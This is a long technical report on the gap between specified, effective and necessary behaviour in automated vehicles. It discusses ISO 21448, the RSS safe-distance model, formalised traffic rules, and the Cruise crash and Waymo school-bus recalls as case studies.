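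P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B|T) × P(E|B,T) × P(H|E,B,T)

This adds the missing conditions and routes, but every probability still needs its own evidence. The formula also covers only harm from combinations that someone has identified, so it cannot account for area 3.

### Mileage as part of the evidence

The 30 million kilometres are evidence of safety only if the test drives resemble future use. Poddey and colleagues rejected mileage as sole proof of safety because nobody can show that resemblance without already knowing which features of the world matter. A fleet that drives mostly on motorways could complete the distance without meeting a pedestrian beside a crossing.

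ISO asks developers to justify that the test conditions are representative. Its example for an emergency brake divides the driving by time of day, speed and weather, with half by day and 5 per cent in fog, for instance. These categories are sensible, but developers had to think of them, and they do not include where a pedestrian stands.

The result also depends on what developers count. In 2019, ISO based the calculation on "unintended behaviours", using criteria that developers set before testing. If they count only departures from the specification, a car with the old crossing rules could drive past any number of pedestrians outside the zone without any of this being recorded. The 2022 edition's example of a validation target refers to hazardous behaviour, which is better, but someone still has to recognise that driving past the pedestrians was hazardous.

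An average rate can also look acceptable even when a fault occurs every time in one place. In 2019, ISO gave the example of a structure that always makes an emergency brake act excessively. Few cars in a fleet may pass it, so the overall rate could be very low, but ISO says the excessive braking may still be unacceptable.

Putze and colleagues consider it well known that driving test miles cannot directly establish an upper limit on the probability of harm from automated driving systems. ISO was less categorical in 2019, when it said that the distances required may be impractical and suggested that developers combine real driving with simulation and experience from similar systems.

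Mileage is still useful as one part of the evidence. A long drive without hazardous events shows that their total rate is probably below some limit, provided the drive is representative and someone would recognise the events. That total includes events from causes nobody has identified, which a calculation from known causes would miss. Mileage also detects frequent problems quickly. If a car behaves hazardously once per 100,000 kilometres on average, there is a 95 per cent chance that it will do so at least once within 300,000 kilometres. Real drives may also reveal situations that developers would not have included in a test. ISO suggests ways of making the drives less predictable, such as telling the drivers of perception test cars that they are testing the sound system.

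### A trajectory planner under analysis

Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, applied the early stages of the 2022 process to software that plans a car's path on German motorways. Every 50 milliseconds, the planner uses model predictive control to predict how the car will move over the next six seconds and search for the best path that avoids collisions. The planner was a generic design for three functions, from level 2 lane centring to a level 4 motorway pilot. To isolate it, they assumed that the rest of the car gave it correct information about the road and other vehicles.

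They selected from the analysis methods in the standard and examined, among other things, the ODD, the architecture, the algorithm and extreme values of the parameters. They numbered 14 functional insufficiencies and 40 triggering conditions, some with several variants. Many came from ordinary motorway situations:

- In congestion, the planner does not help form the lane that drivers open for ambulances and police.
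- It cannot avoid an obstacle by driving between two lanes or on the hard shoulder.
- It may find no valid path if a vehicle ahead reverses, because the ODD says that all vehicles drive forwards.
- It ignores a car close behind in the same lane, so sudden braking may cause a collision.
- Where lanes merge and the right of way is unclear, it may wait indefinitely.

Two reasonable figures in a specification can be unsafe together. The planner looks only six seconds ahead, so the car must be able to stop within six seconds in case there is an obstacle just beyond that range. Conrad and Schildbach therefore limit the speed to six seconds times the available deceleration. At 130 km/h, the car needs about 6 m/s², which a good road allows. But the original ODD allowed this speed on roads with a friction coefficient as low as 0.15, which permits only about 1.5 m/s². On such a road, the limit would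 be about 32 km/h.

The analysis led them to change the planner and the ODD. They added a backup planner on a separate computer, with a more accurate tyre model and no constraints for comfort or traffic rules. They also added special driving modes for encounters with, for example, ambulances and wrong-way drivers. The new ODD excludes temperatures below 4°C and motorways without game fences. To prevent oscillations between the planner and the steering and speed controller, the planner now keeps the first four steps of its previous path, which delays its reaction by 0.2 seconds. The formula for the speed limit, another of the corrections, doesn't include this delay, so the limit is slightly less effective.

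Some problems were moved to the surrounding system rather than solved. For example, that system now has to detect when drivers are opening a lane for an ambulance and tell the planner to change mode. Whoever installs the planner has to check this new assumption. Unclear right of way remains unsolved because the planner would have to predict how other drivers will respond to the car.

The study shows that an analysis on paper can find serious omissions before anyone builds a car, but not how many the analysis missed. Conrad and Schildbach did not run the large simulation study needed to confirm the problems they suspected at extreme parameter values, and they found some of the triggering conditions by brainstorming.

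### A duty to find errors, with little help in finding them

The 2022 standard requires developers to identify insufficiencies of specification, but critics say it does not explain how. Czarnecki and Kuwajima write that ISO suggests analysing the system architecture to find potential functional insufficiencies, including performance insufficiencies, but gives no concrete method. Conrad and Schildbach had to interpret analysis techniques that the standard describes only in very general terms. Putze and colleagues write that the binding requirements appear only in the statements of objectives, which are abstract.

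Both editions of ISO 21448 list many methods, including the analysis of requirements and boundary values, and the 2019 edition also includes guessing errors from experience. Developers can choose the methods that suit their product, which is useful in a standard that covers systems from emergency brakes to robotaxis. But the lists give no criteria for when an analysis is complete, and they make performance insufficiencies easier to find than insufficiencies of specification. A team can measure a detector against its specified range, but it has no document to check the choice of range against.

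The method Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose has some of the same difficulty. They want analysts to examine both the specified behaviour and departures from it, which are found with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less". These turn "brake for a stationary vehicle" into no braking, too much braking and too little. For the old crossing rule, they give a car that does not stop for a pedestrian in the zone, or that brakes too hard or too gently for her. They do not prompt the analyst to ask whether the pedestrian might be standing outside the zone.

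## Attempts to write down the necessary behaviour (2017 to 2026)

Engineers could find gaps in a specification more easily by comparing it with a written account of the necessary behaviour. Nobody can write a complete account for a public road, but since 2017 researchers have tried to express parts of it as distance formulas, logical rules and rankings of rules. All of these attempts rely on assumptions about the world, and they differ mainly in how easily others can find and dispute those assumptions.

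### What an incomplete specification does to blame and compensation

*Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) combines engineering, medicine, law and philosophy to examine the problem. It calls the difference between what people intend a system to do and its explicit specification the "semantic gap". It attributes the gap to three causes: the surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe completely, the system itself is complex and hard to predict, and people hand over decisions they used to make themselves.

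The specification never had to include a human driver's judgement. A driver who sees a man waving from the kerb can usually work out whether the man needs help or is greeting a friend. When the car makes the decisions instead, its developers need to have planned for such encounters, and for situations in which no option is completely safe.

Developers can narrow the gap by keeping the car to carefully mapped streets, using machine learning only where its errors would do little harm, or leaving a human in charge. Burton and colleagues point out that these measures also restrict what the car can do. Developers who train a system on examples instead of writing rules still have to show that it has learned what they intended.

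The semantic gap also makes it harder to blame anyone. Burton and colleagues use an account of moral responsibility in which people deserve blame for an action only if they had enough control for it to reflect their intentions and understood its likely consequences. The developers of the old crossing rules wanted the car to protect pedestrians, and they may not have foreseen that it would drive past one. But they could still deserve blame if they never asked where else pedestrians might stand, because negligent ignorance is no excuse.

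Compensation is a separate problem, which Burton and colleagues explain using English law. If a delivery company's driver negligently hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can claim against both the driver and the company, which is liable for its employee's negligence even if it did nothing wrong. If the company replaces the driver with an automated van, the pedestrian can no longer rely on a driver's negligence, because a van is not a legal person and cannot be negligent. The pedestrian then has to prove that the company itself was at fault, perhaps for neglecting maintenance, or claim against the manufacturer.

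A claim against the manufacturer under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 needs no proof of fault, but she has to show that the van was less safe than people are generally entitled to expect. That is difficult if it met the official standards. The manufacturer also has a defence if the defect arose after the sale, or if nobody could have discovered it with the knowledge of the time. A claim over the old crossing rules might succeed, since people have always crossed the road near crossings. A claim would be much harder if the van had failed to recognise a kind of scooter invented after its sale. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 narrows this gap for road accidents by making the insurer of a self-driving vehicle compensate the victim in most cases.

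To reduce the responsibility gap, Burton and colleagues want engineers, lawyers and others to judge borderline cases together during design. They adapt reflective equilibrium, a method associated with the philosopher John Rawls. The group might decide that a car may exceed the speed limit to avoid an obstacle, compare this judgement with a principle such as obeying the law, and revise whichever they find less convincing. Simulation can be used to find cases in which harm is likely whatever the car does. This process helps developers understand and control the car's behaviour better, but they still have to turn each judgement into a requirement.

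### A formula for a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a mathematical model of the minimum requirements that every self-driving car should satisfy. They accept that a car cannot avoid every accident through its own behaviour, because another driver can always run into it. RSS is meant to guarantee that the car will never *cause* an accident, according to *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018).

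For two cars in the same lane, RSS considers a worst case. The car in front brakes as hard as it can, at a rate *B*. The car behind takes *ρ* seconds to respond, accelerates at *a* during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least *b*. The safe distance is how far the rear car travels before stopping, minus how far the front car travels:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and a negative result counts as zero. If the gap falls below *d*, the situation is dangerous and the rear car must brake.

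Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 seconds, and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at 6 m/s², the safe distance is 39 metres. If it can brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps because of worn tyres, the safe distance is 79 metres. A rear car that keeps 39 metres away because it is assumed to brake at 6 m/s², but manages only 4 m/s², would in the worst case hit the front car at about 64 km/h.

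*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a proof, written with the theorem prover KeYmaera X, that cars obeying RSS do not collide in the direction of travel. Like Zave and Jackson's argument about the airbag, the proof guarantees safety only if its assumptions are true, and worn tyres can make them false.

The proof is still useful because it shows which assumptions are sufficient. The same work turns the verified model into program code while preserving the safety proof, and derives monitors that measure how well a simulation agrees with the model. If simulation exposes a fault in code from an unverified model, the developers can trace the counterexample back to the model. They could check the braking rate of a real car in a similar way.

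RSS also depends on how other road users behave. *Vision Zero* (2019), which extends the model to driver assistance, offers formal guarantees of safety "when all agents comply with RSS". IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers of such models must consider. Salem and colleagues note that it covers only assumptions about motion and leaves further refinement to regulators and manufacturers. The standard also does not specify how those assumptions should change with the operational design domain or the intended behaviour.

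Some of the choices behind the numbers are social. RSS is supposed to permit assertive but not aggressive driving, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) points out that the line between them depends on what a society accepts. *Certification of Highly Automated Vehicles for Use on UK Roads* (Koopman, Hierons and Khastgir, 2019), a report for the self-driving company Five AI, discusses models of blame from Mobileye and the Technical University of Munich. It objects that the most recent definition of blameless driving would limit a car to 10–15 mph near a child playing by parked cars, where people drive safely at 20–25 mph.

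A rough calculation shows how such a limit can arise. If a car responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 5 metres to stop from 12 mph and 11 metres from 20 mph. A driver passing at 20 mph therefore assumes that the child won't run out less than 11 metres ahead. That assumption is usually correct, but whether it is correct often enough depends on how much risk to a child people will accept in exchange for faster traffic.

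### Traffic rules in logic

Most requirements for drivers are written in traffic codes rather than as formulas. Rizaldi and colleagues, and later several other groups, translated parts of the German code directly into formal logic, so a computer can check whether a planned or recorded drive obeys those rules.

The translation is harder than it looks. Take the rule that a car must keep off a crossing while a pedestrian is in the zone next to it. A simple version in temporal logic, which can express statements about time, is

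G(z → ¬e)

G means "at every moment", *z* means that a pedestrian is in the zone, and *e* means that the car is on the crossing. A car that is halfway across when a pedestrian walks up would break this rule, although the driver has done nothing wrong. It would be better to forbid only entering the crossing:

G((z ∧ ¬e) → X¬e)

X means "at the next moment", so a car that is already on the crossing may now continue. But if the pedestrian steps into the zone when the car is one metre away, the car will break the rule however hard it brakes. The engineers have to add an exception for a car that can no longer stop and specify a braking rate to define when that is, although a human driver who reads "give way" needs none of these details.

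Irvine and colleagues (2023) developed a structured language for traffic rules that is closer to ordinary English. A rule in it might read "When a pedestrian is in the zone, the car shall not enter the crossing." A lawyer is more likely to notice a mistake in such a sentence than in a formula. Salem and colleagues think the language also helps trace each concept back to the original law, but they would add a machine-readable version.

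Koopman and colleagues wanted a public, machine-readable "Digital Highway Code". It would include the exceptions that drivers learn from experience, such as when a car may cross the centre line to get around an obstacle, mount the pavement, or pass a broken traffic light. It would also cover politeness, such as when to let another car merge. Each certificate would cover one operational design domain and its code, and a manufacturer would need a further certificate to operate the car under different conditions or rules.

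With a public code, a manufacturer would no longer both choose how to interpret the traffic rules and test its cars against that interpretation. The interpretation could still be incomplete, so Koopman and colleagues want developers to keep looking on the road for missing requirements, including those that arise from unfamiliar hazards and from the ways people respond to automated cars.

### Which rule to break first

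Traffic rules can conflict, and a plain list of them does not specify which rule a car should put first. Censi and colleagues proposed ranking the rules in a "rulebook" and measuring how badly each possible plan breaks each rule. One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule it breaks more badly, it does better on some higher-ranked rule.

In this example, a broken-down lorry blocks a car's lane, and a solid line separates that lane from the oncoming one. The figures below are invented.

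| Plan | Collision | Distance driven over the solid line | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drive round the lorry at once | Yes, with an oncoming car | 12 m | None |
| Wait for a gap, then drive round | No | 12 m | 20 seconds |
| Stay behind the lorry | No | 0 m | Until someone tows it away |

Everyone would rank avoiding a collision highest. If not crossing the solid line ranks second and avoiding delay last, the best plan is to stay behind the lorry, perhaps for hours. If avoiding delay ranks second, the car waits for a gap and drives round, as most people would, but it would also cross a solid line to save ten seconds behind a slow tractor. The developers could leave the two rules unranked, but then neither plan counts as better than the other.

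The right ranking therefore depends on the situation. Salem and colleagues criticise the original proposal for not explaining how to select a rulebook for each situation. Researchers later introduced a situation-aware version, but someone still has to decide which ranking suits a broken-down lorry and which suits a tractor. Salem and colleagues want developers to record the reasons for these decisions as they design the car.

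### From the traffic code to one junction

Salem and colleagues propose their own method for keeping such records, the Semantic Norm Behavior Analysis. They tried it on the pedestrian crossing used as an example since the start of this report.

The method separates norm behaviour from target behaviour. Norm behaviour is what law, society and ethics require of road users in general, and it may be vague or contradictory. Target behaviour is what the engineers choose for one scenario. For example, norm behaviour requires a driver to give way to pedestrians but not to hold up traffic without good reason. These requirements conflict when someone at a crossing is looking at her phone. The target behaviour for that scenario might be to slow down and stop only if she turns towards the road.

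Neither norm behaviour nor target behaviour is quite the same as necessary behaviour. Norm behaviour includes only what the chosen sources contain, and engineers may resolve a conflict badly when they define the target behaviour. But if they keep the two separate, a reviewer can see what they started with and how they interpreted it.

| Step | What the team does | What it did for the crossing |
| --- | --- | --- |
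| 1 | Analyses the sources | Examined the section of the German traffic code on crossings and its administrative guideline |
| 2a | Models the relevant things and relations in ontologies | Described the signs, the pedestrian, the car and two possible manoeuvres |
| 2b | Writes rules that connect facts to manoeuvres | Specified when the car has to stop |
| 3 | Checks the result | Ran a reasoner, then compared the manoeuvres with what people expect |

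In step 1 the team borrowed the method German lawyers use to assess a case. They began with a neutral question about the driver's duties at the crossing and collected the relevant law. They then listed the facts that must be true for the law to apply, such as a valid crossing and a pedestrian who foreseeably intends to use it, compared them with the scenario and reached a conclusion. The team found this list especially useful for talking to lawyers, because lawyers need it to decide whether a law applies and engineers need it to connect what is on the road with what the car should do.

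An ontology is a formal vocabulary of things and the relations between them. The team used one ontology for the car's surroundings and another for its behaviour, including the legal source of each requirement. A grid of twelve zones around the car links the two. For example, if the painted lines are in the second zone straight ahead, a rule infers that the car has detected them. Further rules combine such facts until they yield a manoeuvre.

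These rules assume perfect perception, because anything in the right zone counts as detected. The team chose this assumption so that they could establish what the car should do when it perceives the situation correctly before considering what happens when it doesn't.

### How the pedestrian disappeared from the rules

Under the rules, the car stops when the pedestrian walks directly onto the crossing (scenario A), but not when she crosses the road between the crossing and the approaching car (scenario B).

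In both scenarios, the legal analysis correctly treated the pedestrian as near the crossing and concluded that the driver had to let her cross. The mistake that led to the harm came in step 2, when "near the crossing" was narrowed to "in the zone next to the crossing". The team had written down the assumption that a pedestrian near a crossing intends to use it. Under this assumption, the car would have stopped in B if "near" had kept its ordinary meaning.

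The reasoner could not detect this because it compared the rules only with one another, not with the legal analysis, which was written as ordinary German legal reasoning rather than in logic. In principle, the languages the team used can leave a question open, since they do not treat a missing fact as false. If the reasoner had found no permitted manoeuvre for scenario B, the engineers would have known that something was missing. Instead, it returned an instruction to keep the lane and the desired speed, which looked like a proper answer.

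The written assumptions did help with the repair, because the team could see which fact depended on the pedestrian's position and change it. They argue that this would have been harder with a direct translation of the traffic code, which links a formula to a section of the law but doesn't record how that section was interpreted. That is plausible, but they did not try the repair with such a translation. They had also included scenario B from the start, so the exercise shows how the method handles a known problem but does not test whether it would reveal new ones.

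Salem and colleagues set nine requirements for a good behaviour specification and reported that the method met five. For example, it bases the specification on people's needs and keeps it consistent across the scenarios considered. They did not test whether the method can adapt to changing needs or technical limits, and it does not yet identify the capabilities a car would require. They assessed manoeuvres only in words, without measuring risk, and did not apply the method to scenarios with exact speeds and distances.

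The method is also hard to scale. The team entered the objects in each scenario by hand, and the reasoner cannot detect a description that is consistent but wrong. The reasoner also produces redundant conclusions that an engineer has to sort out. Ten features of a road scene with three possible values each would give 59,049 combinations, far too many to model this way. Rules that cover many scenarios at once would reduce the work, but the team says that more general rules are less traceable. Traffic law differs between EU countries, so a manufacturer would have to repeat part of the analysis for each one.

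### Revising the specification by risk

The analysis can show that a car would drive past a pedestrian, but not how urgently the specification needs to change. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem and colleagues add a procedure for this. It begins with the risk from behaviour that the car is specified to show. If that risk is too high, the team changes the specification or restricts where the car operates, then assesses the risk again. Once it is acceptable, the team adds the risk from departures from the specification, such as a camera missing a pedestrian. The condition for stopping is

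r_specified + r_deviation < r_acceptable

In an example with the same crossing rules, a fleet of 1,000 vans drives in Berlin for 22 hours a day, a total of about 8 million hours a year. Salem and colleagues assume that each van has three near misses a year with pedestrians at crossings, and that one near miss in 3,000 is a fatal collision. This gives one death a year across the fleet, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ per hour of driving.

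For comparison, they found a single accident that killed a pedestrian at a crossing in Berlin between 2006 and 2011. Vehicles in the city drive about 359 million hours a year, so the rate is about 4.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ deaths per hour. (The paper gives the annual distance as 8.623 million kilometres, but the calculation requires 8.623 billion.) The vans would be about 270 times as dangerous at crossings as ordinary traffic, and would therefore fail the chosen criterion that automated driving should carry less risk than human driving.

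Salem and colleagues offer the figures only as an illustration, and the vans' accident rate is purely an assumption. One death in six years is also a weak basis for comparison. But the conclusion does not depend on the exact Berlin figure, because the vans would still be more than 50 times as dangerous if the true rate for human drivers were five times higher.

The team responds with a safety goal, to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users at crossings, and a requirement that the car detect pedestrians' intention to cross "reliably". The team still has to quantify "reliably", based on the size of the risk reduction. The new requirement can also create risks. For example, a car that stops more often for people near crossings may be hit from behind more often. The team therefore has to repeat the analysis with the revised specification.

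This procedure discourages endless repairs to the rules by giving the team a reason to stop. But it needs an agreed limit for acceptable risk, a list of hazards and a catalogue of scenarios. If the catalogue omits a pedestrian outside the zone, the sum does not include the risk to her.

### Rules that are vague on purpose

Lawyers have a more basic objection to formal traffic rules. Lawmakers often deliberately leave terms undefined so that courts can apply a law to cases nobody expected. A judge can decide whether someone on a new kind of scooter "foreseeably intends" to cross without waiting for parliament to amend the code. Replacing those words with a formula based on a position in a grid removes this flexibility. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that German legal scholars do not generally consider it permissible to formalise the law, and they do not claim that their method guarantees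 legal compliance.

They defend formal rules as a record of how developers have interpreted the law. A car has to do something when a pedestrian stands near a crossing, so somebody has to decide what "foreseeably" means for the car, even if only by choosing a threshold in the software. If the developers write down their interpretation, a lawyer can dispute it before the car goes on sale. The record may also matter in court, because German and European product liability law covers design defects.

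This answers the objection about vagueness well, provided that developers revise their interpretation when courts revise theirs. It also partly answers the complaint that formulas hide assumptions. RSS has a symbol for the braking rate of the rear car, which an engineer can measure, but a direct translation of a traffic rule may contain a similar number with no explanation of where it came from.

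Salem and colleagues' method does not answer the objection about completeness. People can write down and check an assumption only if someone has noticed it, and in the crossing example the team wrote down one meaning of "near" while its rules used another. A reasoner can show that the rules are consistent, but not that they are complete. Salem and colleagues therefore combine their method with monitoring after the car is on sale.

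Later work has not removed this difficulty. Burton and McDermid (2023), in *Closing the gaps*, connect the growing complexity of automated systems in an open context with uncertainty about their safety, particularly in SOTIF. Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (December 2025), in *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, were still looking for ways to make the safety case for such systems as strong as the one for conventional systems. They identify extensions to existing methods that together "may go some way to reducing" the remaining gaps.

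## Vehicles that followed their design when something else was needed (2023 to 2026)

Companies rarely publish the specifications of their automated cars, so outsiders usually have to infer them from investigation reports, recall filings and the changes a company makes afterwards. Occasionally the record is clear. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a driving automation system that its maker had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 mph. The cars did what the maker had specified, but traffic law required a full stop, and a recall followed. In most other cases, at least one of the three behaviours is harder to establish.

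### A car that stopped and moved again

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco beside a Nissan with a human driver. When the light turned green, both cars set off towards a pedestrian crossing on the far side of the junction, where a woman was walking against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. It then drove forward again, dragging her about 20 feet.

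Cruise commissioned a legal report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with a California regulator. Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports' timelines, disputed some of their conclusions, and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

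| Seconds from the car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −7.9 | The woman steps onto the crossing | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The paths predicted for her and the Nissan suggest a collision | Still rising |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The software commands braking and steering | 19.1 mph |
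| 0 | The car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over | Up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good | 0 |

The car more than doubled its speed while the woman was in its lane. A machine-learned model had correctly predicted that she would be out of the way before the car arrived. But California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian on a crossing to take due care and to slow down or do whatever else is necessary to protect the pedestrian. Koopman says that the car "potentially" broke this rule. The qualifier is fair because the law allows measures other than slowing down, although it is hard to count speeding up as one of them.

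The public version of Exponent's report doesn't show whether Cruise specified this acceleration or it resulted from what the model had learned, because Cruise blacked out most of the description of how the software planned the car's path.

The record is clearer about how the software handled the Nissan. It compared the predicted paths of the woman and the Nissan with the Cruise car's own planned path, but did not check whether the Nissan might hit the woman. Once she had left the Cruise car's lane, the software did not predict that she would return. Koopman reports that Cruise staff later described the difficulty of tracking her with terms such as "insane hypothetical". The exact sequence was unusual, but as Koopman points out, she could also have seen the Nissan coming and run back the way she came, which would not have been unusual.

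### Could the car have missed her?

Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented any contact. The woman landed in the lane at that moment, so the software would have had to react instantly. Koopman concludes that it was physically possible for the car to stop in time, while Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted when the Nissan hit her.

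Exponent's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its own figure. When the Nissan hit the woman, the Cruise car was still about 23 metres from the point where it would hit her. If it had started to brake half a second after the Nissan hit her, at a moderate 4 m/s², it would have stopped after about 12 metres. A human driver might well have failed to do this, since Exponent allows two to three seconds for a person to respond to an unexpected hazard at night. But the woman needed a car that slowed down as soon as someone was hit in the next lane, whether or not a typical driver would have done so.

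### Perception error, map error and rule

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or pulled it over out of traffic. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the choice depended on who was involved, where the impact was, and how severe it seemed. After a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay there. The software treated a side impact as less severe, so the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane.

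The woman was so close to the front of the car that its lidar sensors could barely detect her. Just before the impact they picked up only a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The sensors could also no longer identify what she was, but this did not affect the choice, because the software treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian.

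The car was already in the outermost lane, so it did not need to move even after a side impact. But a second error, a wrong label for the edge of that lane in the car's map, led the software to search for a better place to stop.

Exponent gives the software mistaking the collision for a side impact as the root cause of the second movement, and an error in the map as a contributing factor. These errors explain why the software applied the rule for pulling over, but not why the rule let a car that had just hit someone drive off one twentieth of a second after stopping, without first establishing where that person was. Even if the car had hit the woman with its side and perceived this correctly, it would have pulled over, and she could have been lying in front of a rear wheel.

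In ISO 21448's terms, the crash therefore involved a performance insufficiency in the sensing and, very probably, an insufficiency of specification in the rule. The second can't be confirmed because Cruise also blacked out its criteria for where a car may pull over.

| Situation | Specified | Effective | Necessary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The woman crosses the car's lane | Not public | Speeds up | Slow down or hold back |
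| The Nissan hits her in the next lane | No provision for a collision between others | Keeps its speed, then speeds up slightly | Brake |
| She lies in front of the car | Emergency braking | Brakes about half a second after she lands | Brake at once |
| The car has hit her head-on | Stay put | Pulls over | Stay put |
| The car has hit someone with its side (hypothetical) | Pull over | Pulls over | Stay put until someone knows where the person is |

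In the fourth row, the specification was right but the effective behaviour departed from it. A better lidar might fix that problem. It would not fix the one in the last row, where the car would follow a specification that was wrong.

Koopman concentrates on the rule, arguing that the position of every vulnerable road user, including anyone under the car, should be unambiguous before the car moves, and that the car should briefly wait for its remote assistants. The assistants connected within five seconds and could see and hear what had happened, but by then the car was already pulling over. I see no good reply to Koopman's argument for collisions with people. The argument is weaker for minor bumps between cars, because a car that waits in traffic after every scrape can cause other accidents. San Francisco had already complained about Cruise cars blocking its streets, and Koopman suspects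 that this criticism influenced the design.

The industry calls the state the car was trying to reach a "minimal risk condition". The name overstates how safe this state is, because SAE defines it as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and a car can meet that definition with a person underneath it.

The dragging ended by luck, because the woman's body held back one of the wheels and the software wrongly classified the mismatch between the wheels as a technical malfunction and slowed the car to a halt. If she had been in a slightly different position under the car, the wheels might have turned freely and the car might have continued for up to 100 feet. In the 2019 diagram by Poddey and colleagues, the stop would count as valid behaviour that a monitor caught by chance.

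### What the recall left open

Cruise recalled the software of all 950 of its driverless cars in November 2023. It wrote in the filing that, with the update, the car would have stayed where it was after the collision, and that pulling over was "not the desired post-collision response". These statements show what Cruise wanted, but not what its rules had required for every kind of collision.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had opened a broader investigation in October 2023 into whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians in the road. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) lists 2,759 incident reports that Cruise supplied, of which 1,113 involved a conflict with a pedestrian. Five of those conflicts were collisions, three of which involved injuries, and the car had tried to avoid the pedestrian in all five.

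NHTSA closed the case in January 2025 because of the recall and because Cruise had gone out of business. But the recall changed only what the cars did after a collision, and nobody ever decided whether it was acceptable for them to accelerate towards a pedestrian who would probably be out of the way in time.

### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

American drivers generally must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, and stay stopped until the signals are off. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a driverless car from Waymo, Google's sister company, driving around such a bus, according to WBHM's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses*. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

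Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus but set off again too soon, before the bus had switched off its lights or retracted its arm.

The law spells out the necessary behaviour here, so it is unusually easy to state. The specified behaviour is harder to state. Waymo's filing confirms a safety defect, but under US law a defect can be a faulty rule as well as a departure from a good one. If the rule was to wait for the signals and the software misread them, the effective behaviour departed from the intended behaviour. If the rules let the car move on too early, the intended behaviour was itself wrong.

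The filing contains weak evidence for the second explanation. It mentions that Waymo designed its system with features to avoid impeding "priority vehicles". Getting out of the way is right for an ambulance but wrong for a school bus, so a rule meant for one could have interfered with how the car responded to the other.

Whether the software changes worked is a separate matter, and there the evidence is better.

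| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 20 August 2025 | Waymo releases the first affected software |
| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens its investigation, PE25013 |
| 5 November 2025 | Waymo releases software outside the recalled range |
| Early December 2025 | Austin's school district has counted 19 illegal passes |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A further incident in Austin |
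| 23 January 2026 | The NTSB, which investigated the Tempe crash, opens its own inquiry |

*Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* gives the software dates, and the NTSB gives the recall figure and the date of the January incident. According to The Robot Report, five of the first 19 passes happened after Waymo had assured the district that its updates would solve the problem. In one of the 19, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. In a letter quoted by Government Technology, the district's lawyers wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended".

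By late January the count had reached 23, and Education Week (2026) reports that violations had continued after the recall. The updates therefore did not eliminate the behaviour, though they may have made it rarer. Waymo claimed that its update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to *Waymo to issue software recall over how robotaxis behave around school buses*. Checking this would require more than a count of violations. It would also require knowing how many stopped buses the cars met before and after the update, and how often human drivers pass the same buses.

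The districts in Atlanta and Austin asked Waymo to stop offering rides while children were getting on and off the buses. This simpler remedy amounts to a smaller operational design domain. It would work whatever the cause of the error, as long as the restricted hours and streets cover the buses, but Waymo would lose business every school day. A software fix costs less but works only if the diagnosis is right, and in January 2026 the NTSB was still trying to determine the probable cause.

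### A cautious rule across a whole fleet

In 2024, Koopman and Widen asked what robotaxis would do if a disaster cut off the power to traffic signals. Cars had already stopped in large numbers several times. One of these incidents was attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, although the concert wasn't on the street where the cars got stuck.

On 20 December 2025, a large part of San Francisco lost power and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo later said that its cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but would sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. The cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

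An example with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose the assistants can answer ten requests a minute and normally receive two. Every car gets a prompt answer, and a test with a handful of cars would not reveal a problem. In a power cut, requests rise to fifteen a minute, five more than the assistants can handle. After an hour, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits half an hour.

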